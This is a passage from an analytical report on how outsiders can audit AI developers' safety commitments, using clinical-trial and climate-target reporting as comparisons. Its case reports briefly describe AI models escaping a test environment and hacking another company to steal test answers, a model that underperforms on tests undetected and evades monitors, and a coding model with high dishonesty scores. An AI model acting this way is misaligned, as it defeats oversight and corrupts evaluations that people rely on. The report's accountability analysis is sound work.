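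In the same project's companion paper, also titled *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) examined replies from 20 of the trial teams and judged that nearly all contained inaccurate or problematic statements. Some teams referred to protocols that the public could not see, and others argued that the changes did not affect their main findings. One team pointed out that it had fixed its outcomes before anyone knew which patients had received which treatment. That is a reasonable defence against the charge of choosing outcomes based on their results, but CONSORT still requires the paper to declare any change made after the trial began.

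Goldacre and colleagues were not neutral, because they were judging replies to their own criticism. But they published all their coding sheets, so the researchers and editors could contest every entry. The team knows of only two errors among the 756 discrepancies it reported.

### What the hidden results showed

A registry can show that a result is missing, but not what the result was. For antidepressants, researchers were able to find the missing results through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the FDA the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials, including those that failed. The FDA also receives the trial plans before the trials start, so a company can't hide a trial or switch its outcomes without the agency knowing.

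*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 drugs with what medical journals published. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of these. The other 36 had negative or questionable results. According to Psychiatric News, only three of them were published as negative, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and 22 were not published.

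A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have seen 48 apparent successes, or 94%. In fact, 38 of the 74 trials succeeded, or 51%. The doctor would also have overestimated how well the drugs work, because the average effect size (the difference between the drug and placebo groups in standard deviations) was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Of the other 15, seven were reported accurately (47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs), six were not published, and two were published only in an article that combined their data. That article also used a different method for handling patients who dropped out, and it reported a significant benefit that neither trial had found by its planned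 method.

The journals still overstated the effect of the newer drugs, reporting 0.29 when the files showed 0.24. The gap disappeared in a second analysis limited to doses the FDA had clearly approved. But the FDA approves the doses that do well in trials, so that analysis leaves out many of the results a company would have had reason to hide.

The eight trials that journals misreported or never published all involved two of the four drugs, desvenlafaxine and vilazodone. For the other two, which were the newest, the journal articles matched the files. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* shows similar variation among the older drugs in the 2008 data, where the share of unpublished trials ranged from 0% to 67% depending on the drug. Assuming an average rate of concealment for every company would therefore have been too harsh on some and too lenient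 on others, and the same could be true of AI developers.

The improvement came after the journals' registration rule of 2005 and a US law of 2007 that requires researchers to post certain results. Turner and colleagues think these changes played a major role, but note that the lawsuits and criticism over antidepressants might have had a similar effect without them. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* covers a wider range of psychiatric and neurological drugs. Of 29 trials from before the law that were not positive, 10 remained unpublished and seven were published with a misleading interpretation. All six such trials from after the law were published, one of them with a misleading interpretation. This is encouraging, but six trials are too few to show how large the improvement was.

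### A legal duty to post results

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires researchers to post the results of certain trials on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of their last measurement of the primary outcome. People disagreed about which trials the law covered until a more detailed rule took effect in 2017. The first results under that rule were due in January 2018. The FDA can fine a trial's sponsor, the organisation responsible for it, more than $10,000 a day for failing to comply.

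DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked every trial in the registry that they could identify as legally required to report results. By September 2019, results were due for 4,209 trials. Sponsors had reported 1,722 of them on time (41%) and 964 late, and had still not reported the other 1,523 (36%). The researchers saw no sign that the FDA had enforced the law.

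Companies were more likely to comply than non-commercial sponsors, and organisations that ran many trials did much better than those that ran few. The US government's own trials had the lowest rate, with 31% reported on time. This suggests that inexperience and neglect explain many of the missing results, since government bodies have less reason than drug companies to hide a failed trial. DeVito and colleagues did not examine whether the missing results were less favourable than the posted ones.

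The law makes clinical trial sponsors responsible for the accuracy of their registry entries, and the FDA can hold them to an entry even if it is vague, outdated or wrong. A sponsor therefore can't excuse a missed deadline by pointing to its own mistake in the registry. AI developers who word a commitment loosely face no similar rule.

More recent figures suggest only modest progress. The FDA announced in April 2026 that it had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results. Its analysis found no results for 29.6% of eligible studies, according to Clinical Leader (2026). Foley's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) specifies that this figure covers studies "highly likely" to fall under the law, so it isn't directly comparable with the 36% from 2019. In these messages, the FDA asked for voluntary compliance. It sent formal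 noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026).

The FDA worries that missing results make successes look more common than they are, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. The agency does not publicly track compliance, but outsiders at the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science do. Their website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, lists individual trials and how many days overdue their results are. They can calculate this because the law sets a deadline and the registry contains the date from which it runs.

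Posted results also don't always match the published paper. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) found at least one discrepancy between the two versions in 74% of the late-stage trials it examined from leading journals.

The FDA also keeps records of studies that companies must carry out, or have agreed to carry out, after a product goes on sale. Hilzenrath's *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (2026) reported that many of these studies are behind schedule or overdue. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026) reported on another analysis, in which companies had completed the studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs. The two findings are compatible, since a company can finish a study late. An auditor of AI commitments should likewise record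 separately whether a company met its deadline and whether it eventually did what it promised.

### Emissions targets that disappeared

Corporate climate targets resemble AI safety commitments more closely than clinical trials do, because companies usually set the targets voluntarily and report their own progress. Finnair, Finland's national airline, had a target for 2020. *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) reports that when 2020 came, the airline's financial statements did not mention the target. Finnair had set two new ones instead: to roughly halve its carbon emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

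Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, looked for such cases among 1,041 companies with targets ending in 2020. Their data came from CDP, which collects climate disclosures from companies. They counted a target as achieved if the company's latest report showed that it had reached the target, and as failed if the company was still reporting on it in 2021 and had fallen short. They counted it as disappeared if the company had stopped reporting on it before 2021 without having reached it.

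By this method, 633 companies (61%) achieved their targets, 88 (8%) failed and 320 (31%) had targets that disappeared. A reader who ignored the last group would calculate a success rate of 633 in 721, or 88%.

Jiang and colleagues could partly check what had happened to the missing targets. Some were absolute targets, which cover a company's total emissions rather than, for example, its emissions per unit of sales. The researchers calculated the outcomes for those from the companies' disclosed emissions and found that 63.2% would have missed. Among the companies that reported an outcome, only 12% had failed. If the 63.2% applied to all 320 companies, about 202 would have missed their targets and 118 would have met them, making the overall success rate about 751 in 1,041, or 72%.

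This estimate is rough, because companies with other kinds of targets may have done better or worse. The definitions also explain part of the gap. A company that reached its target early and then stopped reporting counts as a success, so the disappeared group contains only companies that had not reached theirs when they last reported. A company that achieved one target and dropped another also counts as a success, so the 61% may be too high.

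Some companies may have had good reasons to drop a target, such as replacing it with a more ambitious one for a later year. On average, the companies whose targets disappeared did not make significantly smaller emissions cuts than those that achieved theirs, but they had more often been behind schedule in earlier years. The pandemic does not explain most cases, since only 15% of these companies dropped their targets in 2020.

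Failures received very little attention. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure. All twelve companies that issued press releases about the outcome of their targets had met them. The media covered 48 of the successes, three of the failures and none of the disappearances. The three companies whose failures were covered, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, had all acknowledged them in their own reports. An auditor who relied on the news would therefore have found only failures that the companies themselves had acknowledged.

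The researchers found no clear penalty for missing a target in share prices, media sentiment or most environmental ratings. Companies' ratings and media coverage did improve after they announced targets. A company could therefore gain from making a promise and lose little by abandoning it.

Companies achieved their climate targets less often in countries that require environmental disclosure, mainly because more targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may prefer dropping a target to missing it. Alternatively, companies in other countries may report successes less accurately. If the first explanation is right, a rule for AI developers would have to require them to report on every earlier commitment, including those they have dropped.

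### How far the comparison applies to AI

In the antidepressant and climate studies, researchers could measure or estimate how far the visible record differed from the full one. The table compares the odds of a good outcome in each record. If everything in the visible record is accurate, the last column is the ratio *a*/*b* from the earlier formula, which is how many times more likely good outcomes are to become public than bad ones. For the antidepressants, that column also includes the effect of negative trials being presented as positive.

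| Record | Good outcomes in the visible record | Good outcomes in the full record | Visible odds divided by true odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older antidepressants | 48 of 51 (94%) | 38 of 74 (51%) | 15 |
| Newer antidepressants | 17 of 24 (71%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 2.4 |
| Emissions targets | 633 of 721 (88%) | about 751 of 1,041 (72%) | about 2.8 |

The ratio of 3 in the earlier invented example is therefore realistic for voluntary reporting. But an auditor should not simply apply one of these figures to an AI developer. The older antidepressants are an extreme case, and Turner and colleagues note that studies of drugs for schizophrenia and anxiety found less bias. The meaning of a good outcome also varies within the table. In the first two rows it is a drug that worked, and in the third it is a target that a company met.

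The comparison holds best for the ways an outcome can go missing. Most forms of outcome switching have an equivalent in safety commitments. A developer that promised to test a model for one danger could publish results for another, or run the promised test after release instead of before. It could keep the name of a capability threshold but change what counts as reaching it. Developers also rewrite their frameworks, and Zhu found that they don't always announce the changes.

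AI has no registry like ClinicalTrials.gov that requires companies to enter each commitment in a standard form, with a measure and a date, before the outcome is known. METR and AI Lab Watch collect commitments, but they have to rely on the companies' own wording. A registry would help only if someone checked the quality of the entries, as the 74 trials without a clear primary outcome show.

AI commitments also lack a common unit. A trial has a list of outcomes, and an emissions target has a percentage and a year, so researchers can count hundreds of similar cases. A promise to protect model weights and a promise to fund research on societal risks have little in common, and a single developer may have made only a few dozen promises. Even if an auditor found out whether the developer kept a few of the promises with missing records, those results might not be a good guide to the rest.

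Turner and colleagues could consult a regulator's files, and Jiang and colleagues could use emissions data that companies had continued to disclose. The most important difference is that many AI commitments, such as those on insider threats, have no comparable outside source. Statistical methods can adjust for unpublished results, but they depend on assumptions about those results.

AI developers may also have a stronger reason than trial sponsors to hide bad outcomes, because a broken safety promise reflects directly on the company, while a failed trial isn't necessarily anyone's fault. For security commitments, however, developers also have reason to keep good conduct secret, so the ratio could be lower than in any row of the table.

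## Case reports of disputed, missed and rewritten AI commitments

Jiang and colleagues could count abandoned climate targets because they started from a list of companies that had set them. Nobody has a comparable list for AI developers. Most evidence of broken safety promises comes from case reports, in which a watchdog group, journalist or researcher says a company seems to have departed from its own policy, and the company usually replies. A careful case report compares the exact wording of one promise with what the company did, so it can sometimes settle how to code a commitment when a scorecard with hundreds of entries can't.

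Case reports can't show how often companies break their promises, because watchdogs look for violations and hardly anyone writes about the promises companies keep. The cases also depend on what companies disclose. xAI published the test score that exceeded its own limit, and OpenAI drew attention to the clause that critics accuse it of breaking. A company that published less would have given its critics less evidence, so ranking companies by their number of cases would favor those that disclose less.

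The Midas Project, which also ran the Seoul tracker, raised most of the cases below. Gallagher presents several of them on the group's behalf in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Readers can check the allegations against OpenAI using the company's own documents. For Google, xAI and Anthropic, Gallagher is the source for both the policy wording and the companies' replies, so the codes for those three are more provisional.

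### The disputed clause in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, in February 2026. The second version of the company's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), was then in force. It sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

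For each level, a table in the framework lists the capability, the risk it creates and the safeguards OpenAI must have. The safeguards for High cybersecurity include protections against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) before "large-scale internal deployment". The disputed phrase is in the risk column, where OpenAI warns that a model able to get past its technical controls could undermine its other safeguards "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

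OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, treats the model as High in cybersecurity because the company could not rule that level out. It was the first model OpenAI had treated this way. OpenAI was monitoring its own staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this fell short of what a formal report on internal safeguards would need. OpenAI also said it had "recently realized" that its framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy.

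The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework, which California law now requires it to follow. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI was "confident" it complied with the law, and that it said substitute tests and its internal experts had found no long-range autonomy in the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI advocacy group, did not find the framework's wording ambiguous, and according to Gallagher, neither did the AI safety writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

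The clause covers OpenAI's own large-scale use of the model, not its release to the public, a distinction the watchdog's account blurs. This doesn't help OpenAI much, because the company described a large monitoring system covering its staff's use of Codex and has not argued that this use was small.

The wording mostly supports the critics. The column on safeguards contains no condition about autonomy. An appendix lists the model's inability to act autonomously as one argument OpenAI may use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. If the requirement applied only to autonomous models, OpenAI would never need that argument.

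OpenAI's reading has some support too. A separate table covers less mature risks, including long-range autonomy, and proposes a misalignment report for models that are High or Critical in any area. That report would add little for cybersecurity if every High model already needed the safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary published in April 2025, before the dispute, interpreted the clause as the critics do but qualified this with "probably".

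Even under its own interpretation, OpenAI needed evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust test for this and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests models on command-line tasks. The system card also reports that the model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, and that US government testers saw it make progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. However, it solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's harder test of multi-stage attacks.

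The best code is *broken*, with a flag for a contested reading. On OpenAI's reading, the code would be *not triggered*, with a flag for weak evidence, so neither reading gives *kept*. *Undecidable* would be too generous, because a company could then remove any broken promise from its record by calling the wording ambiguous afterwards. Courts often interpret an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it, and auditors have good reason to do the same.

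### The promise to halt development

The question of autonomy came up again in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported that the models appeared to have worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that this met even OpenAI's condition for the misalignment safeguards. He is probably right about those models, but the incident doesn't show that the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability.

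Several experts also thought the models had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had promised that, at that level, it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The company did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical, but promised a technical report after a review.

Johnston acknowledged that the threshold left room for argument. It refers to zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this incident may not have been severe enough. But a model also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. This second criterion does not mention severity.

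OpenAI's position changed over the following weeks. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be Critical. The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and was preparing another version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that the model met the Critical threshold, and OpenAI released the model two days later.

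OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes much stronger internal safeguards than the company had reported in February. They include monitoring of all the model's tool use, with alerts to staff who can stop it, and alignment tests that it must pass before internal use. OpenAI paused work that did not meet these requirements until it complied.

That is substantial action, but pausing one planned training run may not amount to halting further development. An auditor would need to know when Astra first met the threshold, when OpenAI decided what a Critical standard required, and what training it did in between. Without that timeline, the promise to halt counts as *undisclosed*.

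### Google's updated Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer reasoning. Google's framework, as Gallagher quotes it, committed the company to evaluating updates that bring "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

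The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group followed up, the spokesperson added that Google had run further safety evaluations and that they supported the launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, and Google published a separate model card (a short report on a model's properties and tests) for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model.

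The jump in the score makes it likely that the commitment applied, although comparing Deep Think with the standard model exaggerates the update's effect. The earlier version of Deep Think would be a fairer baseline. The inference about the underlying model is plausible, but the timing of a release doesn't prove it.

Neither point would show that Google broke its promise. Gallagher quotes a commitment to evaluate, not to publish, and Google says it did evaluate. Outsiders lack evidence that the additional tests covered the dangers listed in the framework and took place before the release, so the code is *undisclosed*. If Google also promised to publish such results by the launch date, that is a separate commitment, and a seven-day delay would break it.

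### Risk tiers that OpenAI did not publish

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. It describes tiers from 1 to 3 for estimating how serious a risk is.

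*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times. The company had published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, its full release in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations. OpenAI had described the two documents in much the same way when it announced the newer one.

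According to Forlini, OpenAI committed to giving each new model a tier in all four categories, and to taking particular precautions at each tier. OpenAI promises less in the framework itself. The framework contains no tiers for harmful manipulation, and OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. The company uses tiers to estimate risks only "where appropriate and practicable", and it does not list separate precautions for each tier. It promises to publish "details of these assessments" when a model launches, but it doesn't say that these will include the tier.

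Readers can also work out some of the missing tiers. The top cybersecurity tier has almost the same wording as the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, so a model that OpenAI calls Critical belongs in Tier 3. The definitions for biological and chemical weapons match in the same way.

Loss of control has no equivalent. OpenAI published relevant evidence on Astra, including that the model can deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and can sometimes evade internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. A Tier 2 model can "reliably evade detection" by many methods and work at roughly the level of a human expert. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI thinks Astra has reached that tier. The company revised the system card six times in September, but none of the changes it logged added a tier.

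The case involves several commitments, which need separate codes. OpenAI promised to review the tiers when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and whether it did is *undisclosed*. It also promised to publish details, and it kept that promise for cybersecurity. For loss of control, the promise is *undecidable* because the text doesn't make clear how much detail is enough. An auditor who codes only the text should not count the missing tiers as broken promises, since OpenAI never clearly promised to publish them. Regulators may still read the law more strictly.

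### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. According to Gallagher, the fuller version came in August, six months after the company's deadline under the Seoul commitments. The deadline deserves the code *broken*. An auditor should also record that xAI eventually published the document.

The August version contained an unusually precise rule. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when a prompt pressures it. One week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding.

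Exempting coding models makes little sense if the rule was about the danger of losing control of a model. Gallagher points out that this danger may be greater in coding models, since they often act on a computer with little supervision. The exemption still makes some sense, because a programmer may care more about whether code works than about how a model answers questions designed to tempt it into lying.

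As Gallagher describes it, the rule had no exception for coding models. On that description, the code is *broken*. This is the clearest such case here because the promise contains a number and the result far exceeds it. If the policy in force at the time turns out to have an exception, the code would change to *not triggered*.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a rate of 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but it falls just below the threshold only if it is a rate of dishonesty. On that reading xAI kept the commitment for that model, though only narrowly. It also shows why each release needs its own entry. A single code for "the MASK commitment" would hide either the broken promise or the kept one.

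### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a promise to pause if a model became too dangerous for the company's safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that promise. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the rule had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. A pause could have been commercially devastating, and competitors would have carried on. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

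Critics see this as the moment when the promise would have mattered. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate the cost. She accepts that the pressure was real, and argues that the policy failed because it bound only Anthropic. She concludes that outsiders should write the standards, which would also answer Kaplan's complaint.

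Gallagher also objects to the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that Anthropic designed to satisfy California's law and published shortly before the law took effect. In her account, the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and its promises are much weaker than the detailed ones in Anthropic's voluntary policy. If she is right, the company could drop the promise to pause without breaching the framework.

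None of this shows that Anthropic ever had to pause and failed to. As far as the public knows, the promise was *not triggered* before Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026. But that depends on Anthropic's assessments of its own models, and Karnofsky's account concerns pressure on those assessments. The public record would look similar whether a company honestly concluded that its models were safe enough or talked itself into that conclusion.

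### Comparing versions of a framework

Anthropic's change attracted attention because the promise was famous. Outsiders have to compare successive versions of a company's commitments to find less prominent changes. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. They argue that outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible adjustment from a retreat without a list of changes and the reasons for them. If companies defined how much risk they accept, outsiders could see any later increase. But all twelve companies in the study scored below 25% on defining it.

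OpenAI's April 2025 revision is easier to judge because it includes a change log and the company explained most of the main changes. The table sorts several of these changes, along with the others described above, by the forms of outcome switching in clinical trials.

| Form | Change to the commitment | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Competitors would continue |
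| Omission | OpenAI removes persuasion from its framework | The risk does not fit its definition of severe harm |
| Silent addition | xAI applies an exception for coding models | The model is for coding |
| Silent addition | OpenAI adds autonomy as a condition for misalignment safeguards | It had always meant this |
| Demotion | OpenAI moves nuclear and radiological risks from its tracked categories to a research list | It can't fully study nuclear weapons outside classified settings |
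| Promotion | OpenAI gives AI self-improvement its own tracked category, separate from other kinds of autonomy | The risk is distinct and may be impossible to reverse |
| Changed measure | OpenAI stops testing safeguards by repeating its capability tests on the protected model, and assesses each safeguard instead | The old method was flawed |

The two silent additions fit that category because each company treated a new condition as if it had been part of the rule from the start, although both stated their positions openly. None of these rewrites changed only the timing of a promise. xAI's late framework was a missed deadline rather than a rewrite.

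The table also contains changes that may be improvements, which a comparison that looks only for weaker wording would miss. A model with good safeguards might pass a repeated capability test because it refuses the questions, even though a determined attacker could still get past the refusals. Testing each safeguard directly could reveal that weakness. Giving self-improvement its own category makes that risk more prominent.

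The effect of other changes is harder to classify. Version 1 of OpenAI's framework also had Low and Medium levels, which the company dropped because they had played no part in its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, concedes that these levels may have had no practical function, since every capable model would be at least Medium and OpenAI could release Medium models anyway, but still values them as a scale for comparing models. Dropping them removed that information while leaving OpenAI's safety obligations much the same.

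Fortune (2025) reported criticism of another clause, which lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the rival. If OpenAI met these conditions, it would be complying with its framework. But Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure risk relative to competitors may all lower their standards together.

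### A rule for scoring rewritten commitments

These cases show that auditors should judge conduct by the text in force when the commitment was triggered, and report withdrawals separately. An auditor should code a violation as *broken* even if the company changed the text afterwards, but not if the company had already withdrawn the promise.

To apply the rule, an auditor records when each version took effect and when it stopped applying, then finds the event that triggered the promise, such as a deadline, a model release or a test result. If the company withdrew or weakened the promise before that event, the auditor lists the change with its date, the company's reason and any replacement. The auditor also lists new and stronger promises from the day they take effect.

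Withdrawals need their own count because they can raise a developer's keep rate even when its behavior is no better. The hypothetical developer in the earlier examples kept 24 of its 40 triggered commitments, or 60%. If it had withdrawn, just before they fell due, eight of the 16 commitments it was going to break, its keep rate would have been 24 out of 32, or 75%. Reporting "75% kept, eight withdrawn" gives readers at least some warning.

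Capability thresholds make the trigger harder to date, because the company chooses when to test and when to announce a conclusion. It could see worrying early results, rewrite the rule and only then declare that the model had reached the threshold. An auditor should flag any weakening of the rule that comes after the first evidence that a threshold might be near. In August 2026, OpenAI had such evidence about Astra while it was preparing a new framework. Its conduct towards Astra that month falls under the framework in force at the time, not the new one.

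The same applies to clarifications. OpenAI published its narrower reading of the misalignment clause together with GPT-5.3-Codex, too late to change the code for that model. It also promised to make the meaning more explicit in future versions. Once it does, an auditor should apply the narrower condition to later models and record the change as a weakening, since the old text did not clearly contain that condition.

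### When a company openly revises a bad rule

Someone might object that this treats honest learning as misconduct. Companies wrote their first frameworks before they had much experience with dangerous models, and some rules were bound to be bad. OpenAI called its framework a "living document" and promised to review it at least once a year, so readers knew it would change. An auditor who punished every revision would encourage companies to keep bad rules or promise as little as possible.

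Much of this is right, which is why a commitment withdrawn before it is triggered does not count as broken. The CONSORT guidelines treat openly declared changes to trial outcomes similarly.

Revising a commitment can do harm even when the company is open about it. The promise to pause was valuable because it was supposed to hold when pausing became expensive, and governments or employees may have relied on it. If a company drops such a promise when pausing is about to become expensive, it may not have broken any commitment, but readers learn how much to trust its other conditional promises. Counting withdrawals separately records this without accusing anyone of lying.

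Whether the new rule deals with the problem also matters more than the reason for the revision. Karnofsky worried that a strict rule gives a company a motive to underestimate its own models. That is a serious flaw, and removing the promise to pause does reduce the motive. Letting outside evaluators decide whether a model had crossed the threshold would have kept the promise and made it harder for the company to act on that motive, although it would not have answered Kaplan's worry about competitors.

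Auditors can partly check whether a developer revised its commitments openly. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. That promise is itself a commitment, and an outsider who saves each version can code it as kept or broken.

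## What a company's silence reveals

Case reports cover promises that somebody has discussed in public. For many other promises, the company publishes nothing and no outsider alleges a breach. Economists have studied the similar problem of what a buyer should conclude when a seller who could prove that a product is good stays silent. Under ideal conditions, the buyer should assume the worst. Those conditions rarely all hold for AI developers, so how much an auditor can learn from silence depends on the commitment.

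### The unravelling argument

Suppose students have grade averages spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and each can show an employer a transcript for free. Smith uses this example to explain the argument in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. If only students with at least 3.8 show their transcripts, the others average 2.9, so an employer who understands what is going on will expect 2.9 from a student who shows nothing. Every student between 2.9 and 3.8 can now do better by showing a transcript. Once they do, the remaining students average only 2.45, and those between 2.45 and 2.9 have a reason to show their transcripts too. This process, which economists call *unravelling*, continues until only the worst students are silent and employers correctly treat a missing transcript as a 2.0.

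Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used boxes of apples to illustrate what a seller's silence reveals. A box holds between zero and 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. The seller can't lie but may say nothing. A buyer should treat an unlabelled box as empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" on it. Similarly, "at least six" must mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Grossman showed that this reasoning holds even if the seller has no competitors and has never dealt with the buyers before.

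Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything relevant.

When a safety commitment can only be kept or broken, Grossman's argument is that companies that kept it will prove it, so a silent company must have broken it. The same reasoning applies to partial statements. Salesforce reported 19 red-teaming exercises but didn't say that they covered all the required risks. A strict reader would conclude that some risks were left out, because a company whose exercises covered them all would have said so.

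That conclusion depends on several assumptions, and each can fail for an AI developer.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The company has proof that it kept the promise, and outsiders know that a company which kept it would have proof | The company did the work but kept no convincing records |
| The company can't lie | Outsiders have to take its word |
| Proof costs nothing to provide or check | Details about security could help a thief |
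| The company gains if outsiders believe it kept the promise | Customers and investors don't care |
| Outsiders draw the right conclusion from silence, and the company expects them to | Readers give silent companies the benefit of the doubt |

Grossman warned that the result fails when disclosure is costly, and urged "extreme caution" about using it to argue against disclosure laws. He also excluded claims that nobody could verify. For example, a doctor can't prove that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, partly because it isn't clear what "best" means. Undecidable commitments have no clear meaning either, so a company can't prove that it kept one, and its silence about one is not evidence of a breach.

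Milgrom's result also requires the buyer to notice when the salesman is holding something back. In a variation, the buyer can absorb only a limited number of test results, so the salesman shows the best ones. The buyer then concludes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown, which is milder than assuming they are terrible. But the buyer has to know how many results exist, which is another reason for auditors to list all of a company's commitments before looking at outcomes.

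### Why companies with good news stay silent

Robert Verrecchia published a model in 1983 in which disclosure has a cost, such as the expense of verifying information or the harm from revealing it to competitors. As Smith explains, a company then discloses only if its news is good enough to be worth the cost. If the cost is *c*, the threshold *T* satisfies

*T* − *c* = the average quality of those below *T*.

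The left side is what a company exactly at the threshold gets by disclosing, and the right side is what it gets by staying silent. If showing a transcript is as much of a burden as losing 0.3 grade points, the threshold is 2.6. Students below 2.6 stay silent, and employers expect their grades to average 2.3. The silent group is still worse than average, but it now includes mediocre students as well as the worst ones. If the burden were equal to losing a full grade point or more, nobody would show a transcript.

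Disclosing information can also become less harmful to a company over time. Christina Zhu's lecture slides, *Verrecchia (1983)*, suggest that this could help explain why companies report some figures late. A developer might likewise be willing to describe its old security system after replacing it, so an auditor should check again later before treating silence as permanent.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not affect the company's future earnings. One explanation is that outsiders can't be sure the manager has any information. A manager who has none can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for uninformed.

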